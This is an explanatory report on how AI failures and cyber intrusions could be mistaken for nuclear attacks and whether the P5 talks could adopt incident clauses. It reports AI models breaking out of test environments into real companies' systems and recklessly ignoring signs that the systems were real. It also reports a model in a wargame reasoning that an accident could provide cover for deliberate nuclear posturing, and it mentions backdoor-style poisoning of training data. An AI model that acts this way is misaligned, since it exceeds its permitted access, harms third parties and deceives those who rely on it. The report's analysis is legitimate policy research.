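# AI and cyber incidents in nuclear risk-reduction talks among the P5 and other nuclear-armed states

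## What are the P5 talks, and what would an AI or cyber incident clause be?

The P5 process is a series of consultations on nuclear weapons among China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their officials have met on and off since 2009, in recent years mostly to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another and discuss what might lead to nuclear war. Artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber operations could create new ways for such a war to start. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the talks as a crucial route to even modest steps on new technologies and crisis communication, although the dialogue has stalled. Whether the talks could produce rules for an AI failure or a cyber intrusion that affects nuclear forces depends on what kind of talks they are and what the rules would say.

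### Five recognised states out of nine

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States have about 83 per cent of the usable ones. China has around 620 and is adding warheads faster than any other country. North Korea has perhaps 60. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all of these are Russian or American, and some are French or British.

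The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. Article IX, in the text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five countries had done so: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in early 2003, according to the US government's page *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. Changing the definition would take a majority of all the treaty's parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so the list is in practice closed.

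The label "P5" comes from the United Nations Security Council, whose permanent members are the same five countries. Some authors write "N5" to distinguish the two roles.

The P5 process began as a British idea. The UK defence secretary proposed a conference of the five in February 2008, and they met in London on 3 and 4 September 2009, according to the official statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026). The chair rotates, and France holds it now. The participants are nuclear policy officials, sometimes undersecretaries or deputy ministers and sometimes technical experts, and heads of state have never met in this format, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The latest known round took place in New York in the week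 of 5 October 2026, and a month later none of the five governments had publicly described it. In *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025), Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state, names three goals that all five share: to understand one another's doctrines and postures, to reassure the NPT's other members that the treaty is alive, and to prepare for the disarmament negotiations that Article VI obliges them to pursue. Countryman adds that the process works by consensus, so any one of the five can hold it up. Sahil Shah, in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), calls it "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body".

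A newer dialogue among China, Russia and the United States is easy to confuse with the P5 process. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the three countries' presidents announced this dialogue on reducing nuclear risks on 19 November 2026, after a meeting in Shenzhen. France and the United Kingdom did not take part, and the presidents' statement set out no steps for managing those risks.

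"P5-plus" is a proposed format for talks between the P5 and one or more of India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. No such body exists. The brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is an obvious argument for creating one. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI judges probably have nuclear-related roles, and an agreement among the P5 alone would bind neither country.

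### Risk reduction and the command system

The most familiar arms control agreements limit weapons. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, was one of them. Risk reduction tries to make nuclear use by accident, mistake or escalation less likely without limiting the number of weapons. Its measures include hotlines between capitals and advance notice of missile launches. Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024), in *Nuclear Risks*, report on a meeting of 14 non-governmental experts from the five countries, who worked from four types of nuclear use: doctrinal (a state follows its declared policy), escalatory (a crisis gets out of hand), unauthorised (someone without authority uses a weapon) and accidental (a machine malfunctions or a person errs). Inadvertent escalation, in which governments misread each other during a crisis, has drawn much of the diplomatic attention. One reason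 is that the tools against it are familiar, and governments can in principle use them without first settling their disputes over weapons and territory. The experts conceded that the last few years had made it hard to keep risk reduction separate from those disputes.

Governments do not agree on what the term "risk reduction" covers. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a compendium for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, draws on more than a hundred official documents and sorts the proposals into eight categories, one of which is arms control and disarmament. Some states, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, worry that risk reduction will become a substitute for disarmament. For AI and cyber incidents, the narrower sense, which excludes limits on weapon numbers, is the useful one, because the danger depends more on how a state's warning and command systems behave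 when something goes wrong than on how many warheads it has.

Those systems are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They include the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track the missile in flight. The warning system combines data from independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, which makes it less likely that one fault will cause false readings in both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The President and military leaders receive the assessment and confer, and the President decides whether to order nuclear use. Command posts then send the order by satellite, aircraft, radio or land line to the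 crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines, who carry it out. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, so all of this must happen in less time than that if the President is to act before the missile lands.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard for the US system as "always/never". A presidential order must always get through, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. These requirements are in tension because a system that responds readily to a real order has less room for checks against a false one. The hardware consists of more than 250 components, some decades old and some commercial. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019) counted fourteen states with NC3 systems, five more than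 have nuclear weapons.

### AI incidents and cyber incidents

Things can go wrong in such a network in several ways, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to write a rule.

In an AI incident, an AI system makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions, possibly without any outsider's involvement. Software that sorts satellite data might label a harmless space launch as a missile attack, or an autonomous drone might cross a border its operators had told it to avoid. In a cyber incident, someone breaks into or disrupts a computer network, with or without using AI, for instance by planting hidden code in a warning centre's computers or by cutting a communications link.

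AI and cyber incidents overlap when an AI system causes the cyber incident. Suppose a military sets an AI agent to probe one network, and the agent breaks into another that carries nuclear orders. The victim sees an intrusion, while the military that deployed the agent may not yet know that it went beyond its instructions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports on a September 2026 dialogue where US and Chinese security experts discussed this kind of case. They warned that if an AI system disrupted a nuclear command network or started a cyber operation by itself, leaders in either capital might have only minutes to judge whether the other side had attacked them.

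A cyber intrusion can also cause an AI error. If an intruder corrupts the data that an AI system relies on, the operators may spend some time looking for a software bug before they suspect an enemy.

### The incident clause

An incident clause specifies what states must or must not do when a defined kind of accident or unexplained event occurs. Several similar agreements date from the cold war, such as those on incidents at sea. Two kinds of clause matter most for AI and cyber incidents.

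A notification duty requires one state to tell another about an event. A clause creating this duty might read: "A party whose AI system has acted outside its instructions, in a way that another party could take for an attack, shall inform that party at once."

A non-interference pledge is a promise not to attack or tamper with another state's NC3. It might read: "No party shall enter, alter or disrupt the computer networks that carry another party's missile warnings or launch orders."

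The pledge requires armed forces and intelligence services to give up access to an adversary's most sensitive networks before any incident occurs. The notification duty takes effect after something has gone wrong, and it requires a government to admit a fault it would rather keep secret. Neither can replace the other. The pledge does not apply when a country's own software fails, because nobody has interfered with it. The notification duty does little about deliberate intrusions, since a spy service that breaks into a command network on purpose has every reason to stay quiet.

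A pledge that covered only deliberate attacks would miss an unintended intrusion by a government's AI system, because the government would not have broken its promise. A duty to notify other states could cover such an intrusion, provided that the government finds out in time what its system has done.

Incident clauses also differ from the principle of human control, which holds that people, not AI systems, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Most diplomacy on AI and nuclear weapons has focused on that principle. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found no dedicated framework for governing AI in nuclear systems and urged states to extend the conversation. A state can fully observe human control and still have an AI incident, because an AI system can produce a false warning that a human officer reads and a human president acts on.

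### Four meanings of "adding a clause"

The P5 process has no treaty text that could be amended to add a clause. The NPT does not provide for the process, and the written output of the talks consists of joint statements, press releases and working papers. A proposal to add an AI or cyber clause to the talks can therefore mean any of four things.

The least demanding option is an agenda item, in which the five agree to discuss AI or cyber incidents. Shah's commentary for the European Leadership Network suggests a dedicated working group on AI and other new technologies, with technologists in the delegations. Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, written with the Strategic Foresight Group, calls for periodic technical meetings of the five and a senior meeting at least every two years. An agenda item obliges nobody to act after the meeting, but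 the consensus rule means the five can quarrel even over the agenda. Countryman writes that disputes over timing, venue and agenda have long served as an excuse for avoiding more intensive talks.

The five could also add a paragraph to a joint statement. They traditionally issue one before the NPT's Review Conferences, which take place about every five years. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they last agreed on a statement in 2022. It reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. A new paragraph could promise non-interference with NC3 or prompt notice of an AI failure. This would be a political promise without the force of a treaty.

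Extending an existing bilateral agreement to all five could create a firmer commitment, depending on the agreement. Countryman suggests two. The first is the 1973 US-Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which is still in effect and commits both sides to consult during crises. However, Countryman asks the five only to reaffirm a statement based on it, which is a weaker commitment than signing it. The second is the understanding Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It states a principle but does not cover what to do after an incident. Unless the additional countries accept the same legal duties as the original two, extending either agreement amounts to adding another paragraph to a joint statement. Notifications would also be more complicated, because five countries form ten pairs. Shah points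 out that no equivalent of the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange arms-control notifications around the clock, connects all five.

The governments could instead write a new agreement, with its own definitions of an incident and its own duties. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* discusses a call for an international treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It takes the idea seriously but warns that negotiations will take time. The P5 process has no negotiating mandate, so the five would have to give their officials one or negotiate elsewhere. But they could open the agreement to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan without changing the NPT's list of five nuclear-weapon states.

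## How could an AI failure or a cyber intrusion be mistaken for a nuclear attack?

Computer faults have shown convincing but false missile attacks on American and Soviet screens, leaving officers only minutes to decide whether to believe them. No such fault or cyber intrusion has ever led to the use of a nuclear weapon, but AI creates new sources of error. AI software can misinterpret sensor data, give false information to the people who brief a president, or break into a foreign network without being told to.

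### How much AI is already in nuclear command systems

Most public information is about the United States. Its early-warning systems use semi-automated tools to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). The Pentagon is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes nuclear uses as "clearly taking a back seat", though it mentions cybersecurity as one use within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

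That may change. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. In August 2026 he listed modernising NC3 and integrating AI among the Pentagon's current tasks, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. He also said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", as GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports. A military that believes this has a reason to adopt AI quickly.

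Some nuclear uses of AI carry little risk of a false alarm. The US Air Force wants AI to help with scattered maintenance data on its ageing Minuteman III missiles, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* places modelling of warhead ageing among the safer uses, and early warning and decision support among the more dangerous. But AI can affect a nuclear decision even if no one installs it in a warning centre. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points to its use in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, which all shape what leaders believe about an adversary.

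Much less is known about the other nuclear-armed states. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure of NC3 systems as opaque. In China, the term NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the US definition includes the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and directing forces.

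### A false warning from the sensors

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The alert carried the system's highest confidence level, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted it because a real American attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and he knew that the system was new and little tested, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). He reported a malfunction. Oko had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missiles in flight.

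Machine-learning software would do the same sorting, and might do it much better. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, according to Agahi. In September 2026 the Pentagon sought AI that could "cut through the confusion of missile defense", as Peck put it in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The system would combine radar, satellite and intelligence data into alerts with a confidence rating within five seconds of receiving the data, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026). The project is for missile defence, not nuclear command, but nuclear warning centres also have too much data and too little time.

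When such software errs, the officers see missile tracks and a score, just as they would in a real attack. They may not be able to find out why the program classified an object as it did, because even a neural network's developers find its reasoning hard to reconstruct. Training is also a weakness. Su and colleagues note that there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from, and there has never been a large nuclear missile attack. Developers can train a program on thousands of harmless launches, but they have to rely on tests and simulations to prepare it for an attack.

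A high confidence score does not establish that an alarm is real either, because that also depends on how likely an attack was in the first place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In quiet times, the daily chance of an attack might be one in a million. False alarms would then outnumber real ones by a hundred to one, and an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might rise to one in a thousand, and the same alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. An officer could reasonably believe it, but would still be wrong about one time in eleven.

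Checking infrared satellites against radar guards against such errors, but AI could weaken that protection if a single model merges the two streams before anyone sees them, since one fault in the model would then affect both. Pressure to warn quickly also weakens it. US policy asks for warning that is "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, but it is hard for a warning to be both unambiguous and timely. For attacks within a region, US Strategic Command's instruction accepts possible false warnings in exchange for more time to alert people, according to Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*.

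The other country is of little help at this point. It has launched nothing, and it does not know that anyone thinks it has.

### Advice that officers trust too much

An AI-generated briefing may be wrong even when the sensors work perfectly. Suppose an AI assistant summarises a day of intercepted messages and troop movements, and wrongly identifies a neighbour's military exercise as cover for a first strike. Analysts cannot check this with radar, because it is a judgement about intent. They would have to go back to the original reports, which the assistant was meant to save them from reading.

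People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgment, a habit known as automation bias. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress are especially prone to it, and that software may give commanders a list of responses that omits more creative ways to end a crisis. Generative AI adds to the problem because it can present false information confidently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if AI shortens decision time so much that people must rely on it to keep up.

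Agahi cites the 2026 US-Israeli campaign against Iran, in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as a case of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. The targeting was conventional, which limits the comparison with a nuclear alert, but an alert would leave less time for checking.

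### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight language models from US and Chinese developers to measure what advice they would give. The researchers varied the wording and the country being advised, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

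Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent of them the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. The variation between runs is harder to excuse, because a staff officer would probably ask the model only once.

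In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

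Payne also built accidents into the games. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent saw the action without being told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident raised it to the maximum, though one of those choices was already a nuclear campaign. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, Claude wrote that the opponent did not know an earlier escalation had been accidental, and that this could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Human governments may see the same advantage in staying silent, which would weaken any rule that relies on them to disclose accidents.

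One study found nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, while Payne's found it in nearly every game. The gap arises partly because a game contains many choices. An average game had about 16 turns with two players choosing in each, so if every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's models faced an opponent who hit back and, in 12 of the 21 games, a deadline. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but rarely in games without one.

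Neither experiment shows what would happen in a real command centre. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in English, gave the models no option to ask for more information, and had no human answers for comparison. Payne's games used fictional states and had winners. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and nobody in either study proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear use. Still, earlier work found similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which five models were all prone to sudden escalation, and Jensen and colleagues cite a US-China game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. These findings are enough reason to test any language model used as an adviser before a crisis.

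### Corrupted data

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A simulated attack, meant for testing, had got into the live warning system. Fighter jets took off before officers had checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. On 3 June 1980, American screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. A faulty computer chip was putting wrong digits into routine messages, and it caused another false alarm three days later.

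Officers resolved these alarms because they could check the original sensors, and because the jumping numbers of 1980 made no sense. An attacker who altered the data would try to avoid such clues. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the most dangerous cyber operations for escalation are those that exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making. A cut cable is obvious, but operators who discover that one data feed is false have to doubt all the others, including those that show nothing wrong.

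AI makes such tampering harder to find. An intruder could corrupt a program's training data long before any crisis, and the program might behave normally until it met a particular pattern. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data can skew a system's advice, and that people may not notice because the system is opaque. The targeted state would either see missiles that are not there or see none and be unable to trust that reading. It could not quickly rule out a software bug or an enemy blinding it before a strike. No confirmed case of such tampering with a nuclear warning system is publicly known.

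### Spying that looks like preparation for a strike

Many satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. US early-warning systems, for example, cover both regional and intercontinental attacks. During a conventional war, an adversary would have good reason to break into such a network just to learn where its shorter-range missiles are being detected.

Suppose a state fighting a conventional war finds foreign code in one of its satellite ground stations. It cannot tell the intruders' purpose from the code, because whoever can copy data from a computer can often also change the data or shut the computer down. The intruders may have wanted information about the conventional fighting, or they may have meant to switch off the missile warnings an hour before a nuclear attack. Only their government knows which, and its denial would provide little reassurance because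 it would deny both.

Schneider adds that much depends on the network's design. Links between conventional and nuclear systems, and complexity in general, raise the risk of unintended escalation. Heavy reliance on a few central nodes creates a different danger, because a state that fears losing its command system in a single attack may use its weapons while it still can. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law allows nuclear use if the country judges that an attack on important strategic targets is on the horizon, and Schneider thinks a small hint that its command system is vulnerable could be enough to prompt nuclear use.

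Researchers who study actual cyber operations, however, find little evidence that they lead to escalation. Governments seem to react less emotionally to hacking than to bombs, and hacking gives them more room to bargain. Schneider reports this work alongside the warnings and complains that much of the writing on nuclear risk rests on guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. Past cyberattacks include serious ones on nuclear development facilities and power grids, but none threatened to cut a government off from its nuclear forces in the middle of a war. The restraint governments have shown so far is therefore weak evidence that they would show it in that situation.

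### A cyber tool that goes beyond its orders

A government knows what it ordered its spies to do in a network, but it may not know what an autonomous AI tool has done there.

AI companies had incidents of this kind in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). CNN reported a similar case at Meta in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported one at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

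Anthropic's incidents took place during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and Anthropic found it in July. It found all three within a day of starting to look. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January.

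Explaining the incidents also took time. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, which had apparently believed the systems were simulated. About six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

If the company were a military and the victim a nuclear command network, the victim would see a competent intrusion, if it noticed anything at all, and might trace it to a foreign government. That government would check its orders, find none, and deny everything in good faith, but a guilty government would also deny it. To prove its innocence, the government would need the tool's records, an explanation that holds up, and a willingness to show both to an adversary. Anthropic had to correct its first account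 even with full access to its own logs and no war going on.

The comparison has limits. In the exercises, the models had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards of the released products. The victims in Anthropic's incidents had basic security weaknesses, and a nuclear command network should be much harder to enter. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the original model, though even 30 per cent would be alarming in a tool that a military aims at foreign networks.

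### Fear for mobile missiles and submarines

States put missiles on trucks and submarines so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all at once. If AI could combine satellite images, radio signals and underwater sensor data well enough to track these missiles, a state might lose its ability to retaliate, or believe that it had lost it.

Here the danger builds without any single alarming event. The threatened side sees more drones near its submarine routes, or learns that an adversary has bought better image analysis. It cannot tell whether the adversary wants to keep watch or prepare a strike, because both require the same tracking. An underwater drone that follows a submarine because of a software error also looks the same as one sent to follow it. Su and colleagues expect that fear of being left behind could push a state to automate more of its own nuclear forces, or to plan to launch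 on warning, before incoming missiles have landed. Under such a plan, a false alarm from a sensor leaves almost no time for someone like Petrov to question it.

This path also has the least public evidence. Militaries keep secret how well they can track submarines or mobile launchers with AI, so outsiders can describe the fear of such tracking but have little basis for judging how well it works.

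### The case that AI lowers the risk

AI might have prevented some past false alarms. Agahi describes programs that compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and others that look for odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument. If software can do in seconds what takes analysts several minutes, leaders could also have those extra minutes to decide, provided the military does not use them to shorten its own timetable.

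In the invented example above, removing nine in ten false alarms could be a large gain. But officers would find the remaining ones harder to doubt, because an alarm during the crisis would now be 99 per cent likely to be real, up from 91. A stricter filter may also reject signals from a real missile, so a military that fears a surprise attack will be reluctant to use one.

Another objection is that all of this will take a long time. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the consequences of military AI depend more on organisations than on any individual model, and that armed forces absorb new technology slowly because they must first change their training, doctrine and routines. Early experience supports this to a degree: Mitchell (2026) reports in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* that some results of AI in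 the US military have fallen short of the hype. Slow adoption is quite plausible for warning centres, which have old hardware and strict procedures, and it would give governments time to agree on rules. It is less reassuring for cyber tools. The models that entered outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, and most of the victims Anthropic could reach learned of it from Anthropic.

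## What have the P5 talks done since 2009?

Since 2009, the P5 process has produced a glossary, a common format for national reports and a widely quoted sentence about nuclear war. It has never produced an agreement on what a government must do when its warning software fails or when someone breaks into a command network. The published results of its ten formal conferences do not mention AI or cyber operations.

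### From laboratory scientists to diplomats

The talks grew out of a 2008 proposal by Des Browne, then the British defence secretary, to host a technical conference of the five countries' nuclear laboratories on how to verify that a state has dismantled its warheads. By the time the five met in London, most of the participants were policy officials and the agenda was much broader, as Hoell and Persbo explain in *Overcoming disunity* (2020), a study based on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts. The change came partly because the NPT's 2005 Review Conference had ended without an agreed document, and the five hoped to prevent a second failure in 2010 by convincing other countries that they took disarmament seriously.

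In London the five compared their doctrines and their definitions of nuclear terms. They also discussed how to respond to nuclear accidents and promised to look for ways to cooperate, according to official texts collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They did not specify whether they meant accidents with weapons or at power stations. Their later conference statements contain no follow-up beyond general support for nuclear safety.

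The table below draws on those texts and, for the latest round, on the Arms Control Association. Ambassadors, experts and working groups also met between the conferences.

| Date | Place | Chair | Format | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 September 2009 | London | UK | Formal conference | First exchange on doctrines, verification and accidents |
| 30 June–1 July 2011 | Paris | France | Formal conference | Working group on a glossary |
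| 27–29 June 2012 | Washington | US | Formal conference | Tour of the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center |
| 18–19 April 2013 | Geneva | Russia | Formal conference | US-Russian briefing on New START |
| 14–15 April 2014 | Beijing | China | Formal conference | Common format for national reports |
| 4–5 February 2015 | London | UK | Formal conference | First session with non-nuclear-weapon states |
| 14–15 September 2016 | Washington | US | Formal conference | Joint statement on the nuclear test ban |
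| 30 January 2019 | Beijing | China | Formal conference | First formal work plan |
| 12–13 February 2020 | London | UK | Formal conference | Agreement to continue the doctrine talks |
| 2–3 December 2021 | Paris | France | Formal conference | Second edition of the glossary |
| 29 February 2024 | Riyadh | Russia | Working level | No published result |
| 23 July 2024 | Geneva | Russia | Working level | No published result |
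| 4 December 2024 | Dubai | China | Expert level | Discussion of doctrines |
| Two meetings by December 2025 | Not public | UK | Not public | Discussion of doctrines and strategic risk |
| Week of 5 October 2026 | New York | France | Not public | No published result |

### Visits, definitions and promises

At the 2012 conference, the American hosts showed the other delegations around their Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The tour came closer to practical incident reporting than anything else the five have done together. It was a voluntary gesture by the host, as was the 2014 visit to a Chinese data centre for detecting nuclear tests.

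Their longest-running project was the glossary. They took up the idea in 2009, and China led the work from 2012. The first edition, in 2015, disappointed some non-nuclear-weapon states because it took a number of its definitions from existing glossaries and lacked disarmament-related terms. P5 officials told Hoell and Persbo that the critics had missed the point. They said Washington and Moscow had learned in their own treaty negotiations how much trouble it can cause when two sides read the same word differently, and that even a borrowed definition becomes more useful when all five states accept it.

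The officials' argument is reasonable, but the work was slow. The five announced in February 2020 that they had finished the second edition. In August 2021 France described it as almost ready to print, and the five endorsed it that December. The pandemic caused part of the delay by postponing the Review Conference where they planned to present it. Even so, the two editions took twelve years. If the five tried to define an AI incident, they would have far fewer existing definitions to draw on.

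The five have been slow to follow through on a shared promise to Southeast Asia. The region's countries have a treaty that makes it a nuclear-weapon-free zone, with a protocol in which the five would promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. In 2013 the five declared themselves ready to sign the protocol as soon as possible, and they returned to the subject at repeated conferences. But Russia had said it would not feel bound if it decided, on its own judgment, that a member of the zone had let in foreign ships or aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Singapore then refused to open the protocol for signature until the five had resolved such reservations. In April 2026 a British minister, Doughty, in *This Treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*, was still promising further discussions. The five did sign the equivalent protocol for Central Asia in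 2014, but that region is landlocked, so visiting warships are hardly an issue there.

Technical work went better. France brokered the common reporting format, and all five sent equipment and staff to a large 2014 exercise in Jordan that rehearsed on-site inspections for the nuclear test ban. On both subjects, the five already had commitments to carry out, and their experts could work on the details.

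The conferences stopped when relations worsened. France had offered to host one in 2017 but did not, and Russia, next in the order, held none in 2018, although lower-level meetings continued. China revived the process after it took the chair in July 2018. At the Beijing conference in January 2019, China was represented by an assistant foreign minister, Russia by a deputy minister, the United States by an under secretary of state, and France and Britain by senior foreign ministry directors. The five agreed on a work plan covering doctrines, the glossary, a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons, the Southeast Asian zone, and peaceful nuclear energy. They also promised to do their utmost to prevent nuclear risks, especially those from miscalculation and misperception. In London a year later, they decided that their experts should deepen the talks on strategic risk reduction.

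France and Russia appeared to agree in January 2020 that the five leaders should hold a summit, and by July all five governments had expressed support, but the leaders never met. President Trump wanted the summit to focus on arms control among the United States, Russia and China, an idea Beijing had repeatedly rejected, and the pandemic made travel difficult.

### The January 2022 statement

On 3 January 2022 the five leaders issued a joint statement that had come out of the Paris conference a month earlier. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won, and said their foremost responsibilities were to avoid war among themselves and to reduce strategic risks. They also repeated that none of their nuclear weapons are targeted at one another or at any other state.

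A less famous passage is more relevant to AI and cyber incidents. In it, the leaders wrote that each of the five intends to maintain and strengthen its "national measures to prevent unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. A launch caused by faulty software or corrupted data would be unintended, so the passage arguably covers it. But it concerns only what each government does at home, and no government promised to tell the others about a failure or to stay out of their command networks.

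Countryman calls the statement historic but says each of the five insisted on extra text that diluted its central sentence. Non-nuclear-weapon states were divided on its value. The Stockholm Initiative, a group that had proposed its own package of risk reduction measures, strongly supported it. The New Agenda Coalition, six countries that press for disarmament, called it an important signal but wanted action to follow. The coalition argued that risk reduction without a direct link to abolishing nuclear weapons feeds "the illusion that we can live with nuclear weapons indefinitely".

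Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement, but none of the five has renounced it. France (2026) told other NPT members in May 2026 that it attached the greatest importance to respecting the statement. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the central sentence was still in the fourth revised draft of the 2026 Review Conference's final document. The conference ended without adopting a final document.

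### Lower-level talks after the invasion

The Paris conference of December 2021 was also the last known meeting of "principals", the undersecretaries and deputy foreign ministers who used to lead the delegations. According to Countryman, by March 2025 senior contacts had almost stopped, and officials two ranks lower were meeting less often than before and discussing only nuclear posture and risk reduction. A year later, according to Shah's commentary for the European Leadership Network, Britain was still cautious about inviting more senior people or widening the agenda because the Western members did not want to treat Russia as if nothing had happened.

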